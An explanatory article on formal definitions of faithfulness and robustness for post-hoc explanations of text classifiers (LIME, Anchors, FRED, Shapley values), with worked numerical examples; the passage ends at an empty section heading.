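# Formal guarantees of faithfulness and robustness for explanations of text classifiers

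## What is a post-hoc explanation of a text prediction?

A post-hoc explanation of a text prediction is an account of which words in a document led an already trained text classifier to its output. A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into classes, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, list sentiment analysis, spam filtering and the triage of medical documents among its uses, and study at length its use in keeping advertisements off web pages with objectionable content.

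A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs agree as closely as possible with the labels people have given a set of example documents. The trained classifier then computes a score for each new document and assigns the document to one of two classes, depending on whether the score is above or below a threshold. Many classifiers also convert the score into a probability, such as 0.91 for "positive". The class assigned to a particular document is the prediction.

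An explainer is a separate procedure that takes a trained classifier and one document and returns an explanation of the classifier's prediction for that document. LIME, Anchors and FRED are three explainers for text. "Post-hoc" means that the explanation comes after training, so the model need not have been designed with explanation in mind. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) contrasts post-hoc methods with "intrinsic" ones, which depend on a model that is interpretable by design. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) calls this alternative "ante hoc". The explanations discussed here are also local, meaning that they concern one prediction, while a global explanation describes the whole model. Cesarini and colleagues place Anchors in a category between local and global, called "cohort", presumably because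 a rule about a few words applies to every document that contains them.

LIME, Anchors and FRED are called model-agnostic because they need no access to the classifier's internals. They submit a document and many altered versions of it, and use only the outputs. LIME uses the probability of a class, while Anchors needs only the class itself. Other post-hoc methods use the classifier's internals, for instance by computing how the score responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word.

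### The usual forms of explanation

An attribution gives every word or token a number for its influence on the prediction. A token is one occurrence of a word or word piece, so a review that contains "good" three times has three tokens of it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that produces attributions, and applied it to a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, but LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On separately collected web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

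Other explainers return a small set of words without numbers. Anchors looks for words that preserve the prediction when they are kept and the rest of the document is changed at random. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives the example {great, not, bad, fine} for a restaurant review that praises the menu and the food, and calls the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". With those four words fixed, 97% of the randomly altered reviews kept the positive prediction. Martens and Provost had earlier defined the opposite kind of set, a minimal set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. One of their explanations for a page classed as adult content includes the word "welcome", which makes sense because such sites often open with a welcome and a request to confirm one's age.

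The remaining form, called a counterfactual explanation, is an altered document that is close to the original but receives a different prediction. It overlaps with the removal sets of Martens and Provost, since deleting such a set produces an altered document of this kind. *Counterfactual explanation algorithms for behavioral and textual data* defines the term by removal, as the evidence without which the system would have decided otherwise. An altered document may also contain new words in place of old ones.

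*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) demonstrates the explanation method FRED on the review "poor drinks, decent food, great service", which a sentiment model classified as positive. FRED's explanation has three parts: a smallest set of tokens whose removal lowers the model's confidence by a chosen fraction, a score for each token, and a few similar reviews that the model classifies as negative.

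### Removing and replacing words

These explainers remove a word and query the classifier again to see how the word affects the prediction. There are several ways to remove a word, and they measure different effects.

LIME deletes words, and when it picks a word it deletes every occurrence. In the default version of Anchors, each token outside the candidate set has a 50% chance of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK", for "unknown", so one "good" may be replaced while another stays. FRED can use either a placeholder or a substitute word of the same part of speech. If the original word carries a sentiment, the substitute carries the opposite one. In one altered copy of the restaurant review, "poor drinks decent food great service" becomes "great drinks decent view slow service".

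A sentence full of "UNK" placeholders resembles nothing in the training data, so the classifier's output on it may reveal little about its behaviour on real text. Anchors can instead use BERT, a neural language model, to fill the gaps, but the FRED paper reports that this takes about ten times as long on small documents and often still produces meaningless sentences. Another option is to replace words with their opposites. If "awful" replaces "great" and the score drops, the drop combines the effects of removing "great" and adding "awful". Lopardo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because swapping "great" for "amazing" would show almost nothing. However, a FRED score computed this way measures something different from a LIME weight, even on the same document.

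Deleting words can only produce documents made of the original words, so it cannot show how adding a new word would change the prediction.

### TF-IDF

A classifier computes with numbers, so something has to turn the document into numbers first. The theoretical work on LIME and Anchors for text mostly assumes TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, an old and simple method. It starts from a corpus of N documents and a dictionary of the D words that occur in it. Each document becomes a list of D numbers, one per dictionary word. For word j the number is

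φ_j = m_j · v_j, where v_j = log((N + 1) / (N_j + 1)) + 1.

Here m_j is the number of times the word occurs in the document (its multiplicity), and N_j is the number of corpus documents that contain it. The weight v_j, called the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words. In a corpus of 999 documents, a word that occurs in all of them has weight 1, one that occurs in 99 has weight 3.30, and one that occurs in 9 has weight 5.61.

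The 1 added at the end keeps words that occur in every document from being ignored, according to the documentation of *TfidfTransformer* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The ones added inside the fraction act as if the corpus held one extra document containing every word once, which prevents division by zero, according to the documentation of scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*.

The length-normalised version divides every entry by the Euclidean length of the whole list:

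φ_j = m_j v_j / √(m_1² v_1² + … + m_D² v_D²).

Normalisation makes long and short documents comparable, but it also makes the entries depend on one another. For example, if both words in the text "bad bad bad fine" have the same weight, the normalised entry for "fine" is 0.32. Deleting every "bad" raises it to 1, even though "fine" itself has not changed. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, use the normalised version because LIME's default code does, and give this dependence as a main reason they need approximations for linear models. The Anchors analysis mainly uses the unnormalised version.

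Both versions discard word order, so "not bad, fine" and "bad, not fine" have identical entries. They also discard the placeholder "UNK" if the corpus never contained it, because it is then not in the dictionary. Replacing a word with "UNK" therefore gives the classifier the same input as deleting the word.

### Classifiers that a person can read

A linear classifier multiplies each TF-IDF entry by a fixed coefficient λ_j, adds the results and adds a constant λ_0, the intercept:

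score = λ_0 + λ_1 φ_1 + … + λ_D φ_D.

The prediction is positive if the score is above 0. Logistic regression follows the same rule, since it converts the score t into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which exceeds one half exactly when t exceeds 0. With plain TF-IDF, every occurrence of word j adds λ_j v_j to the score, whatever else the document contains, so anyone who has the coefficients can calculate each word's contribution. With normalised TF-IDF, the size of each contribution also depends on the rest of the document, but the signs of the contributions and their proportions within a document stay the same.

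An if-then word rule is even simpler. One such rule in the Anchors analysis classifies a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". Reading the rule is enough to see that only those two words matter.

A decision tree is a sequence of such tests in which the outcome of one determines the next. Mardaoui and Garreau use a tree that outputs 1 if "food" occurs, and otherwise outputs 1 only if "about" and "everything" both occur. Write z_1, z_2 and z_3 for the presence (1) or absence (0) of the three words, and the tree becomes the formula

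z_1 + (1 − z_1) · z_2 · z_3.

One reads a prediction by following the path that the document takes. For a review without the word "about", the formula reduces to z_1, so the prediction depends only on the word "food".

Any definition of "readable" needs a condition on size. Martens and Provost point out that text classifiers often have tens of thousands to millions of word features, and that even linear models and trees are very hard to understand at this scale. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about linear models in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute to one prediction. The difficulty is smaller when a linear model classifies a short document, because only words that occur in the document add anything to the intercept, and a review may have only a few dozen distinct words.

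A deep text model, a neural network with many layers, has no such list. Today it is usually a transformer, which recomputes the internal numbers for each token from the tokens around it. The word "bad" can therefore push the score in opposite directions in "not bad, fine" and "bad, not fine". This use of context is a large part of why these models are accurate, but it also means that no single parameter holds the effect of "bad". BERT has roughly 340 million parameters by Mardaoui and Garreau's count, and far larger models have followed. Madsen and colleagues give an invented example in which a sentiment model assigns the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" a probability of only 0.18 of being negative, the correct class. A user might want to know whether "handsome" caused the error, but inspecting the parameters would not show this.

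### Testing explainers where the answer is known

People want explainers most for deep text models, where a wrong explanation is also hardest to notice. If an explainer attributes a prediction to the word "handsome", the user has nothing to compare the claim with, and a false explanation can look as plausible as a true one. Madsen and colleagues report that post-hoc methods are commonly criticized for providing false explanations.

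An explanation of an interpretable classifier can be checked against the classifier itself. If a rule depends on "very" and "good" and the explainer highlights "restaurant", the explanation is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues ran this kind of test in the original LIME paper. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, then counted how many of those words appeared in each explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. A rival procedure, which greedily removed the word with the most effect, did much worse on the trees than on the logistic regressions.

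The tree above shows how that can happen. Take a review that contains "food", "about" and "everything". Delete "food" and the output is still 1, thanks to the other two words. Delete "about" or "everything" and it is still 1, thanks to "food". A procedure that tries one word at a time would find that nothing in the review matters. On a deep model the same blind spot would probably have gone unnoticed. (The test is one-sided, though. It counts the important words that an explanation misses and does not separately penalise irrelevant words that it includes.)

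An experiment shows how an explainer behaves only on the documents tested. Mardaoui and Garreau, for LIME, and Lopardo and colleagues, for Anchors, went further and proved what the explainer returns on simple classifiers for every document that meets the stated assumptions. Mardaoui and Garreau call it "a risky bet" to use explainers on far more complex models without such guarantees.

Even when the classifier is known, one must specify what an explanation claims before calling it faithful. For the rule about "very" and "good", a set of words that guarantees the positive prediction must contain both, while a set whose removal changes the prediction needs only one of them. Both answers are correct. An explainer that fails on a word rule is certainly defective, but one that succeeds may do so because the rule is simple, and whether it would also succeed on a deep text model remains an open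 question.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the review has five tokens: good, good, good, superb, slow. The classifier is linear with plain TF-IDF, and the per-occurrence amounts in the table are the products λ_j v_j.

| Word | Multiplicity | Added per occurrence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| superb | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| slow | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| intercept | | | −0.5 |
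| **Score** | | | **3.5** |

The score is above 0, so the prediction is positive. "Superb" is the strongest single token, but "good" contributes more in total because it occurs three times. Which word is more important therefore depends on whether we compare single occurrences or all occurrences of each word. Deleting one "good" lowers the score to 2.5, deleting "superb" lowers it to 1.5, and deleting all three occurrences of "good" lowers it to 0.5. The prediction stays positive each time, so the differences appear only in the score.

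## When is an explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. If a sentiment model relies on the word "Friday" because of an accident in its training data, an explanation that names "Friday" is faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people don't know which words the model relied on and wouldn't need an explanation if they did.

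The informal definition does not specify what "how the model reached its prediction" means. Most formal definitions use only outputs, comparing the score of the original document with the scores of other documents. They therefore treat two classifiers that compute the same function by different steps as the same classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the field's hidden assumptions. The assumption is strong, but a model-agnostic explainer such as LIME can use only outputs.

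In the formulas below, f(x) is the classifier's score for document x, c(x) is the predicted class, and S is a set of tokens from x.

### Closeness of a surrogate

A surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the classifier on documents close to x. LIME draws altered copies z_1, …, z_n of the document, records in a list z_i′ of ones and zeros which words each copy keeps, and looks for the linear function g that makes

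Σ_i π(z_i) · (f(z_i) − g(z_i′))²

small. The weight π(z_i) is larger for copies that resemble x more. The explanation consists of the coefficients of g, and it is faithful in this sense if the remaining sum is small.

A related measure, called infidelity, applies to any attribution. It removes words at random, adds up their attributions and compares the total with the actual drop in the score:

infidelity = E[(sum of the removed words' attributions − drop in f)²].

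For the five-token review (good, good, good, superb, slow), the attribution 1, 1, 1, 2, −1 has infidelity 0 under deletion because the classifier is linear and each value is the amount its token adds.

Completeness is a much weaker requirement. It holds when the attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and the score of an empty document. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among the measures of faithfulness in use and warns that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially. In the example, the words together add 4 to the intercept, so an attribution that gives 4 to "slow" and 0 to every other word is complete, even though "slow" lowers the score.

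### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For explanations that select words, the most common measures come from ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)
sufficiency(S) = f(x) − f(S only).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because the selected words alone should nearly preserve it. (Despite the name, high "sufficiency" means that the words do not suffice.) Both measures are still used. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to the top 10% to 50% of tokens as ranked by LIME and Kernel SHAP, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies them to legal texts.

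The score of the five-token review is 3.5, which gives these values:

| S | Score without S | Comprehensiveness | Score of S only | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| all three "good" | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| one "good" | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| superb and all three "good" | −1.5 | 5 | 4.5 | −1 |

Both measures rank "good" above "superb" only if all occurrences of "good" are treated as one word. Longer explanations have an advantage, so DeYoung and colleagues compare explanations at fixed percentages of the tokens.

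The two measures add up to 4 in every row because, for a linear classifier with plain TF-IDF, comprehensiveness is the total contribution of the words in S and sufficiency is the total contribution of the words outside it. Improving one therefore improves the other, so both measures rank any two sets in the same order. Converting the scores to probabilities changes the numbers but not the rankings.

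When words interact, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule that returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9. The set {very, good} alone also gets 0.9, so its sufficiency is a perfect 0, but removing it leaves "nice" and a score of 0.7, so its comprehensiveness is only 0.2. The set {good, nice} has worse sufficiency, 0.2, but better comprehensiveness, 0.9, because removing it lowers the score to 0.

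Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add infidelity to the comparison. They construct a model with four features and a score of 20 on the input, where removing each feature separately lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has infidelity 0 if the test removes single features. However, the model scores only 1 when given just the top two features, and this attribution ranks last of the three they compare on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They conclude that these measures test different claims and that the choice among them must depend on the explanation's purpose.

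### Precision and sufficient sets

Small changes in the score may not matter to a user who only wants to know why a review counted as positive. Precision therefore looks at the class:

precision(S) = P(c(z) = c(x), given that z keeps S),

where z is a randomly altered copy of x. The set S is faithful in this sense if its precision exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. Anchors works with this definition.

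Suppose each token of the five-token review outside S is kept with probability 1/2 and otherwise deleted. If S contains a single "good", the prediction fails only when "slow" is kept and the other three positive tokens are all deleted. This has probability 1/16, so the precision is 0.94. The empty set already has precision 0.84, because most random deletions leave the review positive. If S contains only "superb", the precision is 1.

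A sufficient set S is the worst-case version, which requires c(z) = c(x) for every permitted z that keeps S, however improbable. Under deletion, "superb" is a sufficient set by itself, because even if every "good" is deleted and "slow" stays, the score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) say that sufficient sets are often too long to be useful. In their invented loan example, six conditions together guarantee approval, but 98% of applicants who meet the two on income and debt ratio are approved.

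### Axioms

One can also place requirements on the explainer as a whole. Write φ_i(f) for the attribution of word i when the model is f. The dummy axiom, also called the null-player axiom, requires φ_i(f) = 0 whenever adding word i to any selection of the other words leaves the score unchanged. The linearity axiom requires

φ_i(f + g) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(g),

so that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Linearity constrains explanations of different models jointly, so one cannot check it on a single explanation.

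Shapley values, which come from game theory, satisfy both axioms. If a document has n words and T stands for a selection that does not include word i, the Shapley value of the word is

φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [f(T with i) − f(T)].

The Shapley value of word i is the average change in the score when the word is added, over all orders in which the words can be added to an empty document. In Camburu and colleagues' review, "nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first or if only "very" is already present, 0.1 if only "good" is present, and nothing if both are. Its average is 0.367, compared with 0.417 for "good" and 0.116 for "very". For the linear review, the order makes no difference, so each word gets its total contribution.

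### Recovering a known rule

Ribeiro and colleagues judge LIME's explanations against the classifier's known rule by counting the words that LIME recovers. Camburu and colleagues show that such a test can have more than one right answer. In their example, the rule gives a score of 0.7 to "The movie was good, it was actually nice." One explanation is that only "nice" matters, because it produces 0.7 on its own. Another is that "good" matters too, because without "nice" the score would be 0.6 rather than 0. The smallest set of words that preserves the score, {nice}, fits the first explanation, while the Shapley values, 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", fit the second.

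Sometimes neither a minimal set nor Shapley values describe the rule well. Another of their models adds up scores for the appearance, smell and taste of a beer. For a review with an "amazing" appearance, a "good" smell and a "bad" taste, the smell and taste scores cancel exactly. The minimal set {amazing, appearance} omits this cancellation. The Shapley values include all six words but give 0.15 to "smell" and 0.03 to "taste", although the model treats the three aspects alike.

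### Consistency and sufficiency across documents

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare explanations of different documents. They draw a second document x′ from the distribution μ of documents that the system will meet in practice, and define

consistency(x) = P(c(x′) = c(x), given that x′ gets the same explanation as x)
local sufficiency(x) = P(c(x′) = c(x), given that the explanation of x also applies to x′).

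Suppose an explainer highlights "superb" in the positive review "superb, slow" and "awful" in the negative review "superb, awful". If these are the only reviews and they are equally common, the explanation "superb" has consistency 1, because only one review receives it. Its local sufficiency is 0.5, because both reviews contain the word but only one is positive.

Shapley values are perfectly consistent. Together with a fixed constant, they add up to the model's output, so two documents with identical values must get the same prediction. LIME has no such guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with a model of two numerical features that outputs 1 when both have the same sign. LIME gives the points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) the same explanation, a weight of 0.44 on the second feature and none on the first, although the model puts them in different classes.

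They also tested four ways of highlighting words for a linear classifier of film reviews. Highlighting the word with the largest coefficient scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Anchors scored 0.54 and 0.61, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Highlighting every word scored 0 on both measures, although the true value of each is 1. This happened because the estimator counts an explanation as a failure if it occurs only once in the sample, and no two reviews shared all their words.

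Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every document gets a unique explanation, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful explainer from one that scores 0.5. This is a serious limit for text, because attributions with many decimals are almost always unique. One has to round or group them before estimating faithfulness, and the estimate depends on how one does it.

### Which definitions imply which

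A sufficient set has precision 1 under every distribution over the permitted changes. A set with precision 1 is also sufficient if every permitted document has positive probability. A high precision below 1 gives no worst-case guarantee. For example, a single "good" has precision 0.94, but a document containing only "good" and "slow" scores −0.5.

Dasgupta and colleagues point out that precision equals local sufficiency if the explainer measures precision on documents drawn from μ. Local sufficiency and consistency are also equal when the explanation is a path through a decision tree, because the explanation applies to exactly the documents that receive it.

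Sufficient sets and the sufficiency score are logically independent, despite their names. The score tests only the document that keeps the chosen words and nothing else, while a sufficient set must preserve the predicted class in every altered document that contains it. "Superb" is a sufficient set, but its sufficiency score is a poor 2, because keeping it alone lowers the model's score from 3.5 to 1.5. Conversely, suppose the words in the review "good, superb, slow" add 1, 2 and −2, with the same intercept of −0.5. The full review and "good" alone both score 0.5, so "good" has a perfect sufficiency score of 0. But "good" is not a sufficient set, because "good" and "slow" together score −1.5, which changes the predicted class.

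The axioms do not guarantee that the highest-scoring words form a sufficient set either. In the "very good" review, "good" and "nice" have the highest Shapley values, but together they score 0.7 instead of 0.9. The whole document is always sufficient, so a sufficient set can contain words that the model ignores. Requiring the set to be minimal excludes these words, because the set would still be sufficient without them.

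Koriche and colleagues connect closeness with precision. They treat a document as a list of features that are present or absent, and use random copies z in which each feature changes independently, with a probability that falls as a parameter σ grows. The classes are +1 and −1, and the fidelity error is the average of (g(z) − f(z))²/4. For a surrogate g that uses k features and reproduces the prediction at x exactly, the bound for a set of words is

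1 − precision ≤ (1 + exp(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

The bound holds because the surrogate still outputs f(x) on copies that keep the k words, so it is wrong exactly where the classifier changes its prediction. These errors are part of the surrogate's total error, and the factor is one over the probability that a copy keeps all k words. With σ = 0, where each word changes half the time, the factor is 4 for two words and 1,024 for ten, which makes the bound useless unless the surrogate fits almost perfectly. A larger σ brings the factor close to 1, but then the guarantee covers only documents very similar to x. In the experiments, LIME's surrogates generally did not reproduce the prediction at x, so the bound does not apply to them without modification.

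Precision does not imply closeness. Under the rule that requires both "very" and "good", keeping both words guarantees the positive class, so their precision is 1. But no linear function matches the rule on all four combinations of the two words, and with σ = 0, the best surrogate Koriche and colleagues allow has a fidelity error of 1/8.

### What takes the place of an absent word?

Every test that alters x has to score a document with words missing, so its result depends on what fills the gaps. "Superb" was a sufficient set when the other words could only be deleted. If an explainer may also replace each "good" with "bad", and each "bad" adds −1, the worst case becomes 2 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, and "superb" is no longer sufficient. Comprehensiveness also changes, because replacing "superb" with an "awful" that adds −2 lowers the score by 4, whereas deleting it lowered the score by 2.

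The axioms and rule recovery depend less on how removed words are filled in. A word that the classifier never reads has no effect under any filling, and reading off a rule requires no altered documents. Computing Shapley values does require them. The measures of Dasgupta and colleagues can use real documents, and depend on the distribution μ rather than on a filling.

Even a readable rule may behave differently when words are hidden from the text. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that scores the smell of a beer by attaching each opinion word to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it returns −0.3, the value of "peculiar". If "Tastes" is hidden, "horrible" attaches to "smell" and lowers the score to −1. "Tastes" therefore has a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar", although the score for the full sentence comes from "peculiar".

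### The out-of-distribution objection

The difficulty is worse with a neural network, because nobody can see by inspecting it how it handles a broken sentence. A document with most of its words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker and colleagues argued that one then cannot tell whether a score drops because information is gone or because the input is strange.

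Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument too weak. They argue that for a particular trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the score to change, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on kinds of input that never occurred in training, the output depends heavily on the random starting values of the parameters and other technical choices. They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, an explainer replaces the word with a mask token and compares the two outputs. The model never saw a lone mask token in training, so its output for that token is largely arbitrary.

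One reply is to choose a better filling for the removed tokens. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models and ten RoBERTa models (a variant of BERT) on each of two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured accuracy under five fillings. Accuracy held up best with mask tokens, or when the attention mechanism skipped the missing tokens. Averaging over plausible words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues took this as a sign that these inputs were further from the training data, though plausible words also add evidence of their own, which could legitimately change a prediction.

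A more thorough reply is to train the model on altered documents. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with half or more of its tokens missing and the same label. Averaged over six datasets, this raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete ones by 0.7 points. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, it also lowered the best comprehensiveness that random search could find from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Part of the explanations' higher apparent quality without this training seems to have come from how easily an unprepared model can be pushed to an extreme output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require both that attributions predict the effects of removing words and that the model has trained on such removals.

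This remedy requires retraining the model, and the explanation then describes the retrained model, so it doesn't help a user who wants to know why an existing spam filter blocked a message. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining without the supposedly important words, but this evaluates many explanations together and cannot show whether any single one is faithful. Training a separate model to score reduced texts avoids strange inputs, but that model may not behave like the original classifier.

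The objection is weak for a linear classifier with plain TF-IDF, because a word adds the same amount to the score whether the document is natural or unnatural.

### Fluent rewrites

The remaining option is to fill the gaps with fluent text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear surrogate but has a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the altered documents. For each document, the language model leaves a chosen set of words exactly as they were and fills the other positions. It writes 20 documents per explanation, half meant to keep the predicted class and half meant to change it. An earlier method, LLiMe, let the language model paraphrase freely, which changes many words at once and makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

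Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, 50 each for sentiment, toxic language and grammatical acceptability. Their main measure is the probability that a word human annotators marked as important gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

| Task | LIME | Integrated Gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
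| Toxic language | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's internals. LIME's results on the last two tasks are well below chance, which noise alone would not explain. The sign of the weights may have contributed.

This is a test of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it measures agreement with people, and only on texts that the classifier got right. Mihaila and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for alignment with human rationales and did not use the perturbation measures of faithfulness. The method can also miss words that the classifier relied on, because the language model selects the replacements that ought to change the class, and the procedure preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. For example, if the classifier relied on "Friday", a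 language model asked to reverse the sentiment would probably replace "great" and leave "Friday" unchanged.

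## When is an explanation robust?

An explanation is robust if it stays the same under changes that should not affect it. Papers on text classifiers use "robustness" and "stability" for at least three properties. Run-to-run stability compares repeated runs of an explainer on one document. Input robustness compares the explanations of two similar documents. Inclusion stability requires the prediction made from the explanation's words alone to stay the same when other words from the document are added back.

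### Run-to-run stability

LIME, Anchors and FRED work with randomly altered copies of the document, so two runs on the same document can return different words. Lopardo and colleagues measure the variation by running the explainer once to obtain a set of words e, running it k more times to obtain e_1, …, e_k, and computing

run-to-run stability = (1/k) Σ_i |e ∩ e_i| / |e ∪ e_i|.

Each fraction is a Jaccard similarity, the number of words that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. For {good, superb} and {superb, slow} it is 1/3. The measure ignores the sizes of attributions, and it depends on whether one compares words or tokens. Suppose an explainer returns a random one of the three "good" tokens in the review (good, good, good, superb, slow). It always returns the same word, so its stability is 1 for words. But two runs pick the same token only a third of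 the time, so its expected stability is 1/3 for tokens.

Lopardo and colleagues compared explainers using restaurant reviews and a RoBERTa classifier. They did two extra runs per review, and the explanations covered about 13% of the tokens.

| Explainer | Run-to-run stability | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRED | 0.925 | 0.517 | 0.548 |
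| LIME | 0.925 | 0.527 | 0.528 |
| Anchors | 0.850 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| SHAP | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.323 |

SHAP, an explainer based on Shapley values, tries every subset of tokens when the document is short, so its results don't vary randomly. It was perfectly stable but did worst on both measures of faithfulness. Fixing the random seed can give any explainer a stability of 1 without improving its explanations.

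### Input robustness

Write E(x) for the explanation of document x. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, define

k(x) = max over x′ near x of [distance between E(x′) and E(x)] / [distance between x′ and x],

where x′ must receive the same predicted class as x. A low value means that the explainer is robust. The formula imitates the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. For a whole dataset, they average k(x) over the documents.

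Both distances require a choice. For the explanations, Ivankay and colleagues use (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of attributions. This is 0 if the lists agree up to scale and 1 if they are exactly opposed. For the texts, they mainly compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a sentence's meaning. They also consider how many grammatical errors an edit adds and how much it raises the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. In a medical setting, *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) replaces the general-purpose embeddings with ones trained on medical text, so that the distance reflects what a specialist would consider a small change.

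One of their examples shows why the denominator matters. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" barely changes the meaning but reduces the correlation between the attributions to −0.05, giving a ratio of 30. Changing "press" to "newspaper" damages the meaning more and leaves a correlation of 0.6, so the ratio is only 1.1.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a measure without a denominator, called max-sensitivity:

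max-sensitivity = max over x′ within distance r of x of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖.

It is at most r times the Lipschitz ratio over the same neighbourhood. Their definition doesn't require x′ to keep the predicted class, so near a decision boundary it also includes changes in the explanation that occur when the class changes.

Nobody can compute the exact maximum for text of realistic length, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 texts of 20 words. Ivankay and colleagues instead search among substitutes that a language model proposes, and replace only a limited share of the words. This search can underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it. A high ratio therefore proves that the explainer is fragile on that document, but a low ratio does not prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed the worst edit.

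### Inclusion stability

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, study explanations that select a set S of tokens. With S also standing for the document that contains only those tokens, the explanation is stable if

c(z) = c(S) for every z with S ⊆ z ⊆ x.

In the five-token review (amounts 1, 1, 1, 2 and −1, intercept −0.5), a single "good" is unstable because adding "slow" lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5 and changes the class. "Superb" alone is stable because the score never falls below 0.5, whichever other tokens are added. Two tokens of "good" are also stable because they still score 0.5 when "slow" is added.

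This property is a form of faithfulness. The full document is one of the permitted z, so a stable S must give the same class as x. S is therefore stable exactly when it is a sufficient set under deletion. An explainer that always returns stable sets can still return different ones from run to run. For example, if it chooses at random between "superb" and two tokens of "good", each set is stable, but two runs may have no word in common.

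If S contains k of a document's n tokens, there are 2^(n−k) documents to check. That is 16 for a one-token explanation of the five-token review, but about 10^57 for a ten-token explanation of a 200-token review. Xue and colleagues therefore define two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius r covers only documents that add at most r tokens to S. Decremental stability with radius r covers only documents that keep S and lack at most r of the other tokens of x. A single "good" has incremental radius 0, since adding "slow" changes the class. Its decremental radius is 2, because the review stays positive if any two of the other tokens are removed, but removing "superb" and both remaining "good" tokens changes the class. If both radii are at least half the number of tokens outside S, rounded up, the explanation is fully stable.

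### Why robustness can conflict with faithfulness

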